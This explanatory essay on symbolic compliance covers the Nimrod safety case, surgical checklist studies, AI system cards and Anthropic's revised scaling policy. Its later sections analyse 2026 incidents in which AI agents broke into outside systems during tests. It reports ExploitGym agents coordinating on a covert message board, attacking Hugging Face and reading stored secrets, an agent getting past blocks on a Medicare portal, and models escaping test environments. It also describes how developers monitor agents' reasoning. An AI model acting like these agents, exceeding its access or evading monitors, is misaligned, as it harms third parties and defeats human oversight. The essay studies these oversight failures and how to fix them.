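Courts can also reward the appearance of compliance. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law, which banned discrimination but didn't make clear what employers had to do to comply. Many set up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. In a 1992 paper, Edelman described these as symbolic structures, which show commitment to the law but may change little about who gets hired. She and her colleagues later analysed 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that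 judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked, so symbolic compliance partly became the legal standard. Edelman acknowledged that some of these offices did good, especially where their staff believed in the law's aims. Compliance with Europe's rules on human oversight could also become symbolic if regulators accept an organisational chart as proof of competence.

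In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) apply this kind of reasoning to safety departments. "Safety work" is what an organisation does to manage safety, such as audits, training and risk assessments. The "safety of work" is whether people avoid injury. The safety of work is hard to demonstrate, so organisations use evidence of safety work instead. Rae and Provan add that an organisation may need safety work even if it prevents no injuries, because without it stakeholders would not trust the organisation to keep operating.

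An observational study of safety professionals gives some support to this theory. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals concentrated on administrative and social tasks and often could not say what a task was for. When their advice conflicted with line managers' objectives, the objectives came first. Two of the study's three researchers had also proposed the theory, so an independent study would be more persuasive.

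### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and touched a pipe carrying very hot air. The fire started in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

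The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for two years at the defence secretary's request. Much of his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), covers the aircraft's safety case, because the ministry had commissioned that document to find this kind of danger.

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. The Nimrod had been in service since 1969, so its engineers had to write one retrospectively, as the aviation consultancy Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* notes. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Three organisations shared the work, and the Haddon-Cave Review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, lists what each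 did wrong.

| Organisation | Its task | What the Review found |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems, the manufacturer | Identify and assess the hazards | It left 40 per cent of them "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and deliberately kept the scale of this from its customer |
| The defence ministry's Nimrod team | Manage and check BAE's work, then deal with the remaining hazards | It put a relatively junior person in charge, did not read the reports carefully and approved the work anyway |
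| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Advise independently | It sent a poorly briefed person to the key meeting and signed off without reading any of BAE's reports |

The pipe that probably ignited the fuel was on the list of hazards, as H73. BAE left that hazard open and unclassified. The ministry's team later rated it "Tolerable", which the Review says it plainly was not. The procedure had directed people to the right place, and a careful engineer would have had to ask what would happen if fuel leaked there.

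Each organisation could assume that another had done the thinking. Meyer and Rowan's idea of good faith explains the behaviour of the ministry's team and QinetiQ fairly well, but not BAE's, if the company knew how much was unfinished and hid it. The wider reason was a belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. That belief gave people little reason to look for trouble, and the Review says the safety case became essentially a "tick-box" exercise.

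The people most likely to disagree with the Nimrod safety case took no part in writing it. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that none of the staff at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, had helped to write it and that very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation. In November 2004, while work on the safety case was still going on, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which the Nimrod Review calls a missed "wake up call".

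The ministry was cutting costs throughout. *The Nimrod Review* reports that a 1998 review of the Nimrod fleet had already warned of low staffing and declining experience, and that the logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20 per cent in five years. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) cites a former senior officer who recalled that ambitious people once had to master airworthiness, but by 2004 had to master their budgets.

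The Nimrod safety case was unfinished whatever started the fire, because 40 per cent of its hazards were still open. BAE said the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. BAE has a point about the physical cause, since most of the wreckage disappeared.

Haddon-Cave says that a proper safety case would have prevented the accident, which seems a little too confident. An engineer who rated hazard H73 correctly would still have needed money for a repair, at a time when the ministry rewarded savings. It is fairly certain, though, that anyone who refused the money would have had to do so knowing the risk, which is much harder than approving a report nobody has read.

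Haddon-Cave listed a dozen faults common in military safety cases, not only the Nimrod's. Consultants made the documents long to justify their invoices and to give them a "thud factor". Engineers wrote them to comply with regulations, and assumed from the start that the equipment was safe. Auditors checked the process and ignored the substance. A former railway inspector had made a similar complaint to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, testifying that auditors tended to follow paper trails when they should have checked what was happening on the ground.

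The UK government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, according to *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), a presentation by the Military Aviation Authority, which Britain set up in response. One of the four it rejected was to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would try to manage dangers rather than prove safety. The name probably matters less than who does the work. The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case kept the usual term but looked for reasons the system was not safe.

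### Two studies of the surgical checklist

The Nimrod case shows how one safety process failed. Researchers have also measured whether surgical checklists help, and two large studies got very different results.

The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items. The surgical team goes through them aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Staff confirm, for example, who the patient is, which operation they are about to do and whether the patient has had antibiotics.

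*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared patients across nearly the whole province in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist.

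| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Patients who died | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Patients with complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |
| Source of the data | Trained staff who followed each patient | Hospital administrative records |

Haynes and colleagues saw deaths fall by almost half, but Urbach and colleagues found no significant change in Ontario. The Ontario study was large enough for this result to be informative. Its 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20 per cent reduction to a 3 per cent increase, which is compatible with a modest benefit but not with an effect as large as the one in the first study. If the small fall in deaths in Ontario was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months.

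#### The checklist was only on paper in Ontario

Lucian Leape, a leading patient safety researcher, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that the checklist probably failed because staff did not really use it. Ontario required hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist, and they reported using it almost every time, but a team can tick every box while the surgeon is still washing his hands. The eight hospitals in the first study had local leaders and a research team to introduce the checklist, while many in Ontario were working to a reporting deadline. Leape also thought that three months was too short for habits to change.

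A study at a Dutch university hospital fits this explanation. Patients were much less likely to die when staff had completed the whole checklist than when staff had completed only part of it. However, staff tend to skip items in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of completing the checklist.

#### The first study overestimated the benefit

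Neither study had a control group of hospitals without a checklist. The eight hospitals that agreed to take part in a safety project may have been improving anyway, and people often work more carefully when researchers are watching. Haynes and colleagues found a clear fall in deaths only in the poorer hospitals, while the fall in richer ones was too small to rule out chance. Ontario's hospitals may already have been doing most of what was on the checklist.

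#### The studies counted different things

Administrative records miss many complications, which is one reason the rate in Ontario was so much lower from the start. If the checklist mainly prevents minor infections that never reach those records, the benefit could not have shown up in the Ontario study. But missing records do not explain the difference in deaths, which hospitals record reliably.

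A later trial in two Norwegian hospitals introduced the checklist to surgical departments in random order, which provided the control group that had been missing. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent, but the fall in deaths was not statistically significant. The checklist probably helps where teams use it as intended, but the first study probably overstated how many lives it saves. In Ontario, reported completion was almost perfect but deaths hardly changed, so a health minister who looked only at the completion figures would have overestimated the programme's success.

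### Late and thin system cards

Checking that an AI developer has published a system card is as easy as checking that a hospital has filed its checklist figures. In 2025 some developers did not manage even to publish a system card.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google had called the March release experimental, but many people were already using the model. The card's first version had six pages and did not mention the company's Frontier Safety Framework. Google later added the results of its tests under that framework. In August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking promises made at an international summit in Seoul the year before. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July and published a card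 in August, after safety researchers at competing companies had criticised the delay.

When a system card is late, outsiders cannot tell whether the tests were late too, or whether the company finished them before the release and took three weeks to write them up. Customers who have to decide whether to use the model in its first weeks must do so without the card. OpenAI's reason is also hard to check, because although GPT-4.1 may well have posed no new danger, the evidence for that would normally be in a system card.

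California's SB 53 now addresses part of this problem. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model, including a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. Publishing late may therefore break the law. The law does much less to prevent thin reports, because a summary can be short and still comply.

Research on model documentation suggests that people write about what they find convenient. Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face. Most cards included a section on how to train the model, but fewer than a fifth had a completed section on its limitations, which are what a person responsible for safety most needs to know. Most of these models are small and harmless, so the result is weak evidence about frontier developers.

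Heger and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 machine-learning practitioners at one large technology company and had them answer a set of questions about their datasets. The practitioners tended to document data when somebody needed it, and they had trouble seeing how some of the questions related to responsible AI, much like the safety professionals who could not say what their tasks were for. Both studies are small, but they suggest that whoever designs a form should be able to tell the people filling it in which decision each answer might change.

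Disclosure seems to be getting worse at the largest companies. Companies averaged 58 points out of 100 in 2024 and 40 in 2025 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics compile from what developers publish about their models. The researchers changed the criteria and the list of companies in between, which may explain part of the fall.

AI also makes paperwork easier to produce. If a language model can draft a convincing risk assessment in a minute, a completed one is even weaker evidence that anybody thought about the risk. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "uncertainty laundering" for turning weakly supported AI output into a polished document that no longer shows the doubts. They recommend that people who approve important decisions write the justification in their own words. This would help only if someone reads the justification, since approvers could copy what they wrote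 on the previous form.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic first published its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. The policy defined levels of danger and the safeguards each level required. If a model became too capable for the safeguards in place, Anthropic would pause until they were adequate. This commitment would have cost the company the most, and many outsiders considered it central to the policy.

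Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that pledge. Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The company added public Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its goals for safety work, and public Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. It also separated the measures it will take by itself from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt.

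Anthropic gave several reasons. If one careful company stops and the others do not, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that stopped loses its influence and its ability to study the most capable models. Tests were also less decisive than Anthropic had hoped, so it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had been slow to act. A single company may also be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against the best-resourced state hackers.

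The first argument is serious, but it applied just as much in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The situation had changed by 2026 mainly because Anthropic had more to lose by keeping it. Anthropic answers that it had hoped other developers and governments would follow. Several developers did publish their own frameworks, but nobody made the pauses binding on everyone. The argument about unclear tests is stronger, because a rule that depends on a threshold cannot work if nobody can tell when a model has reached it. But that uncertainty could instead be a reason to demand a larger safety margin.

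The news site Transformer headlined its report on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR saw the new policy as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He liked the emphasis on public reporting, but worried that without firm thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

The new condition also makes the promise weakest when competition is most intense, because at most one company can have a significant lead over all the others. If every developer adopted the same rule and the leading three were close together, none would have to pause, however dangerous their models were. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it is ahead. OpenAI had moved in a similar direction in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable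 safeguards.

### Changing a rule and ignoring it

Anthropic's revision weakened the policy in one important respect, but it was not decoupling, because the company changed the text, said so and gave its reasons. Outsiders therefore knew they could no longer count on a pause. If Anthropic had kept the pledge and quietly trained the next model without the required safeguards, the policy would have looked stricter but been less useful.

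The defence ministry's Nimrod team had a Safety Management Plan but did not follow it, so anyone who judged the team by its plan would have been misled. The failure was more visible at NASA, where people inside the organisation could see every waiver of the launch constraint on the shuttle's boosters. After enough waivers, the constraint no longer prevented launches.

Changing a safety rule openly can still be dangerous. A company that relaxes its rules a little each year, explaining each change publicly, may end up accepting risks it would have rejected at the start, much as NASA did. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security requirement so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, about a week before it first applied that level of protection to a model. The timing is suspicious, since a rule takes no effort to keep until it applies. But people also often discover that a rule is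 impractical only when they have to carry it out.

Under SB 53, a large developer may change its safety framework, but if the change is material, it has to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows the framework. It seems right to treat open changes more leniently than quiet violations. If critics and regulators punished open changes more severely, companies would learn to keep strict rules on paper and make exceptions in private.

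A company's written policy is an imperfect guide to what it will do. BAE, QinetiQ and the ministry had many obligations and met few of them. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security, after it had dropped its pledge and no longer had a general obligation to pause. But a delay that depends on the judgement of current executives is easier to abandon than one they have promised to the public.

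### What written records are good for

Despite the failure of the Nimrod safety case, Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" if people use them properly. Writing an argument down makes people state their assumptions, which others can then challenge. Kroll and colleagues add that a safety case can record who makes each claim, who challenges it and who decides between them. They mention a study in which a sociologist was especially good at challenging claims.

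Outsiders also rely mainly on records to check a company's claims. Reviewers could find the overlap among DeepMind's tests of situational awareness only because the company had published them. Critics could say exactly what Anthropic had dropped because they could compare the old policy with the new one. Even the Nimrod's bad safety case was useful after the accident, when its list of open hazards helped Haddon-Cave establish what each organisation had failed to do.

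A developer that publishes 200 pages of tests gives journalists and competitors far more to criticise than one that publishes six, and readers may conclude that its model is more dangerous. This puts careful companies at a disadvantage and gives developers a reason to say little. Critics can weaken that incentive by treating a missing test result as a fault in itself, rather than criticising only the results they can read. Mandatory audits could also help if the auditors examine the work itself as well as the documents.

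Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed forces write safety cases themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and make them succinct and easy to understand. But outsiders need detail. Cullen's earlier rail inquiry suggested that a safety case can meet both needs if it is brief, states the methods used, and shows readers where to find the details.

For an AI company, that could mean a ten-page argument about the few dangers that matter most, linked to the full test results. Tim Kelly and John McDermid, safety engineers at the University of York, would have the company argue that it controls the risks, since no system is absolutely safe, and say openly where it still has work to do. An executive could read ten pages before a launch meeting, and would find it harder to claim afterwards that she had not seen the page on unsolved problems.

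## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about the people in charge?

In 2026, AI agents from several companies got into other organisations' computer systems during tests and research tasks. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations, and Google confirmed an incident of its own. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems before release. In most of these cases, we can tell how long people took to notice and whom they told.

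| Incident | When it happened | When the company noticed | When it told those affected | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, from the Australian government |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April, exact dates unknown | 24 July | 27 July (it reached two of the three) | 30 July |
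| Google | May, exact date unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September |

Months passed between Google's incident and its confirmation. Without a date of discovery, it is unclear whether nobody noticed during that time or people knew and kept it to themselves. These failures would need different remedies, so the dates alone are not enough to draw a conclusion about Google's staff.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

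OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release, could attack software. To measure their full ability, it ran a set of exercises called ExploitGym without the safeguards its customers' versions have. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they began leaving each other messages on a shared internal service. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that between 8 and 13 July about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files this way, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

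According to OpenAI's technical report, staff saw signs of trouble three times before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that the agents had improvised a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

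The third sign was harder to overlook. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service, and the next day responders discovered that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes the agents had found. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

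OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". But responders had described the board on 27 June, and another team had seen it about a month earlier. The information had been inside the company for around six weeks without reaching the people who could have connected the reports.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face noticed the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected its data. On 19 July, another alert, about activity inside OpenAI's own network that had played no part in the attack, led OpenAI's responders to the ExploitGym agents. While investigating it, they found Hugging Face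 credentials, and they contacted the company on 20 July.

That was nine days after the attack began and 23 days after the on-call staff let the test continue. OpenAI found the connection partly by luck. Hugging Face might well have found it anyway, because it had come across the address of OpenAI's internal service in its own investigation.

### Why nobody stopped the tests in time

The staff who made the decision on 27 June were watching a test in which agents were supposed to hack things, so an agent scanning a network may have looked like it was doing its job. OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts its responders handled that month. If there were hundreds and nearly all were harmless, the staff made an ordinary decision that turned out badly and looks like an obvious mistake only in hindsight.

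What happened in July is harder to excuse as a mistake that was clear only in hindsight, because by then the responders had evidence of a successful break-in. They repaired the weaknesses, as security staff usually do. The decision to resume two days later suggests that nobody with enough authority treated the agents' behaviour as a problem in its own right. NASA's engineers went further when they kept flying shuttles with a joint they had not repaired.

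Technical faults also contributed. The agents used previously unknown software flaws, and many had been given tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. But somebody has to check whether a test can be passed, and software flaws don't explain why people who had seen the warnings let the test continue.

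The evidence that expertise was scarce is mixed. OpenAI says that this kind of behaviour does not fit neatly into its usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can require people from alignment, safety, security and model training. The responders evidently understood networks. Colleagues who understood why a model might organise other models may have been available but not included in the discussion. In its account of the decision, OpenAI doesn't say who was on duty, how many they were or whether they could have stopped the test themselves. The departures of safety leaders in July can't explain the decision, which was made in June.

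The agents sent roughly 13,500 messages and files a day, too many for reviewers to read in full. At half a minute each, they would have occupied more than 20 people for five hours a day. Nobody needed to read them all, though, because a monitoring program could have picked up what one agent wrote in its reasoning when it came across the board: "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". OpenAI already had programs for monitoring models' reasoning, but it had used them mainly on its staff's coding agents and much less on research tests. The company had directed its attention elsewhere, so adding reviewers in the same places would not have fixed the problem.

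The loss best supported by the evidence is that people with concerns went unheard. The May team's observation and the responders' finding did not reach the leaders. Two employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring, but nothing changed in time. However, OpenAI doesn't say in its report whether the May team told anyone. The team may have raised the alarm and got no answer, or may not have realised there was anything to report.

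OpenAI also had a procedure, an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. It is now adding rules to specify which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part and who may pause a test. This suggests that the old plan left those points unclear. Staff who follow an incomplete plan differ from the Nimrod's engineers, who did not keep to their safety plan.

### What METR was able to check

Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from OpenAI. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at the company, but their task was to explain the agents' behaviour. Their scope did not include how OpenAI had run its investigation or what it planned to change. METR's work therefore does not independently verify OpenAI's account of monitoring, staffing and responsibility.

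METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the text notes it. METR also admits that, while drafting and editing, it kept in mind that the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It stands by its findings, but an investigator who needed no invitation might have worded some of them more sharply.

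The investigators received about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Even a good outside team with full access to the records may not have time to read them.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got round blocks on the Medicare statistics portal and read non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Services Australia, the Australian agency in charge, rated the impact as low.

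Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the breach in a review it started after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November, reports that the review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. It took up to 55 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to send the email.

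The first delay fits a lack of attention. People cannot read billions of runs, and a program found this one only after the company decided to search old records. The second delay must have another cause, because the security staff knew by then. OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company later conceded it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

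Checking first has some merit, since a false alarm would waste a government's time and make it less likely to believe the next one. But OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face within a day of finding its credentials, when it knew much less. That case was easier in one respect, because OpenAI already dealt with the company, which was investigating an attack at the time. In the Medicare case OpenAI wrote to a public address for reporting security flaws, which suggests that nobody had decided beforehand whom to contact in a foreign government. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that Sam Altman had acknowledged that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here" (Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*).

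Tom's Hardware also reports that on 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, along with six incidents that did not include this one. Cases that affect another organisation go on a slower track. Publishing them later is reasonable because the victim may need time to fix the vulnerability, but that doesn't justify a delay in telling the victim.

The Australian side lost time too. Staff at Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline the same evening. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September. That day a minister's aide asked whether the agency had involved Australia's AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up earlier in the year. The agency had not, and the aide recommended telling the institute soon, "as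 we will get asked when they were advised".

The country had an AI safety institute, but the agency's routine for security incidents did not lead staff to contact it. This is the clearest sign in any of these cases of an arrangement that existed mainly on paper. The agency's head of cybersecurity said that staff had first concentrated on verifying the flaw, limiting it and looking for further damage. That was probably the right order for a minor breach, and calling the institute earlier might have changed very little.

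### Anthropic and its contractor

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July led Anthropic to look through its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, stopped all cyber tests the same day and had found three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic later counted four incidents in tests built by the same contractor.

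Staff found in about a day what nobody had noticed for roughly 12 to 16 weeks. Scarce expertise or faded skill is therefore an unlikely explanation, since staff recognised the problem once they looked. In most cases they had not looked closely earlier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally had a program review only a sample of the records afterwards.

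The three incidents took place in six runs, or one run in every 23,500. A 5 per cent sample would have had about a 26 per cent chance of including at least one of the six (1 − 0.95⁶), so Anthropic could have sampled conscientiously for months and still missed them.

Another explanation is that the work was split between Anthropic and a contractor, Irregular. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but the test environment was connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic shares the responsibility, since it chose the contractor and supplied the model. Neither company knew about the connection until July, and each could assume that the other had checked, as with the three organisations behind the Nimrod's safety case. Anthropic says that both could have examined the records more thoroughly, and that it is approaching the fixes as if the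 responsibility were its alone. Irregular was carrying out its own investigation, which may reach a different conclusion from Anthropic's about who misunderstood whom.

Anthropic also changed its account of the cause. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By the end of August it blamed both operational security and the models, which had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Early accounts of an incident can be sincere and still omit something important, which is one reason for an outside investigation. METR has agreed to conduct one. Its 5 November report on Anthropic covered a separate subject, how much AI speeds up the company's research.

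### Exercises that arrived faster than staff could vet them

The best evidence that people had too much to review comes from Anthropic, though it concerns training rather than the tests at Irregular. Models practise for rewards on exercises called reinforcement-learning environments, and a model that gets away with cheating in one may learn to cheat elsewhere. Anthropic uses a program to check the exercises, and a person decides what to do about each one it flags.

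Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing exercises faster than its systems could vet them, and faults were appearing faster than it could filter or fix them. This means the review load was above 1. In April the company froze all changes to these exercises for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged over 10 per cent of the exercises then in use for faults such as tasks that did not work or rewards a model could get by cheating, and reinstated them only after fixing them.

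Some reviewers had also dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so faulty exercises stayed in use longer than they should have. This is the closest any of the cases comes to evidence of faded skill, but the evidence is weak. The reviewers may have been tired, may never have learned to recognise such faults, or may have stopped trusting a warning program that was often wrong. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need to know how many warnings each person handled, how many were false, and how well the same people had done a year earlier. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of the incidents contain no such comparison, so they don't show whether skill had faded at either company.

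Anthropic suspects that faulty training exercises contributed to the incidents. To test this, it deliberately trained a model on 80 such exercises. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that faulty exercises can cause this kind of behaviour, but not that they caused the incidents, because training a model only on exercises known to be faulty is far worse than any ordinary model's training.

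### Anthropic moved 150 engineers before the incidents came to light

From early April, Anthropic put security ahead of much of its other work. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, reassigned some researchers who had been training models, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before its members could return, and most had done so by early summer. By Anthropic's account, the transfer came months before anyone discovered the incidents, although ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents it as part of the company's response to them.

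The first incidents happened in the same month that the effort began, which matters for judging the measure. Anthropic says the work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". A company can therefore add many people and still leave a gap because none of them is assigned to look there. When staff loans end, the engineers may take useful habits back to their products, but the security teams lose what those engineers had learned about the systems.

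After July, Anthropic paused cyber tests of unreleased models, and some of the riskier training for several weeks. It built a program that blocks an agent's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It now asks outside testers to verify before every test that the environment is sealed and that the exercise can be solved. These checks take little effort, and they give a named party the job that each side had apparently left to the other. By the end of August the cyber tests were running again, but some training exercises still needed human review.

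The amount of work to check may grow faster than a company can match by moving staff. Anthropic employees who use its most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These are informal estimates, and people tend to overestimate their own productivity. Even if the true figure were 3, vetting would have to become much faster, or the company would have to freeze changes again.

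### OpenAI changed what counts as a reason to stop

OpenAI is extending its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and tests, and aims to cover every task in which a model has tools. The company wants staff to be told of worrying activity within 30 minutes of when it is detected. The most serious alerts go to people on duty around the clock, who may end the experiment. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

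That last rule is probably the most important, because responders now need a reason to let a test continue. On 27 June they needed a reason to stop it, much as Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the Challenger launch was unsafe.

On 19 July, the security tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems. Under the new timetable, the pause would have come at about 13:00. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the new rules, because it assumes that staff could have halted everything at once, and OpenAI is still building the tools to do that.

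OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company improved the monitoring after learning what the agents had done, so this is weak evidence that it would catch the next incident. An alert did reach people on 27 June, and they decided to continue.

The new rule could also fail the way Anthropic's review did. Each pause delays somebody's experiment, and a responder who has seen 50 false alarms in a row will be tempted to call the next one false within the half hour. The risk depends on how many alerts each responder gets and how many are real, and OpenAI's report gives neither figure.

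Pauses relieve this pressure for a while. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down work with the family of research models behind most of the attack, and two days later it stopped all training and use of the model itself. In late August it was still holding back Astra, its next major model, and it later imposed a broader pause on training, testing and tool use. During a pause, staff have fewer agents to watch and more time to repair their oversight arrangements. When work resumes, the same people will have to supervise more capable models with whatever routines they have built by then.

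## How can one test whether the capability is real, and what restores it?

OpenAI and Anthropic spent much of the autumn of 2026 rebuilding their oversight routines. Board members, regulators and auditors have to test such routines to know whether they work, because an organisational chart or a completion rate looks the same when they don't.

Six tests would give a fair answer to whether the capability is real. They are listed roughly in order of how disruptive they are. They borrow methods that software engineers, aviation regulators and accident investigators already use, though no AI company seems to have published results from all six. The assessor should not report to the people under assessment, and should personally draw every sample from raw records, because managers who choose the sample can control the result.

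### Six tests for an assessor

#### Who can do each essential task alone?

The assessor asks for a list of the tasks that no release should go ahead without, such as running the test for biological weapons knowledge or cutting off an agent's network access. For each task, the list should name the people who have done it from start to finish without help, with the date and the model. The list is easy to check because logs of past test runs usually show who started them.

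It is a bad result if the list names only one person for a task, or names three but none of them has done it since the company changed models. Managers can make the list look better by defining tasks so broadly that everyone qualifies ("model evaluation" may have 20 names), or by adding people who only watched. To check for this, the assessor can pick two tasks and ask the second person listed for each to do it that week while the first is away.

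#### Is there enough time to review?

An assessor can get the number of decisions from the system's logs and the available hours from reviewers' calendars. How long a decision should take is harder to establish, because the logs show only how long people took. The assessor can time two experienced reviewers, who gain nothing from a low figure, as they work carefully through 30 recent decisions. If they need four minutes for a typical decision and the median approval in the logs took 20 seconds, most approvals are probably not real reviews, even if the team has no backlog.

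A review load near or above 1 is a bad result too. A team that averages 0.7 can include a specialist with a load of 1.5, so the assessor needs a figure for each kind of decision. A company can halve its load on paper by assuming that a review takes two minutes instead of four. It can also reclassify decisions as routine so that nobody has to review them. Comparing the number of reviewed decisions with everything the agents did, for both this quarter and last, would expose this reclassification.

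#### How many planted errors do reviewers find?

People with enough time may still miss mistakes, and planting known errors among the cases they review can reveal this. The evidence to ask for is the test cases, who wrote them, the share of planted errors found and the share of sound cases wrongly flagged.

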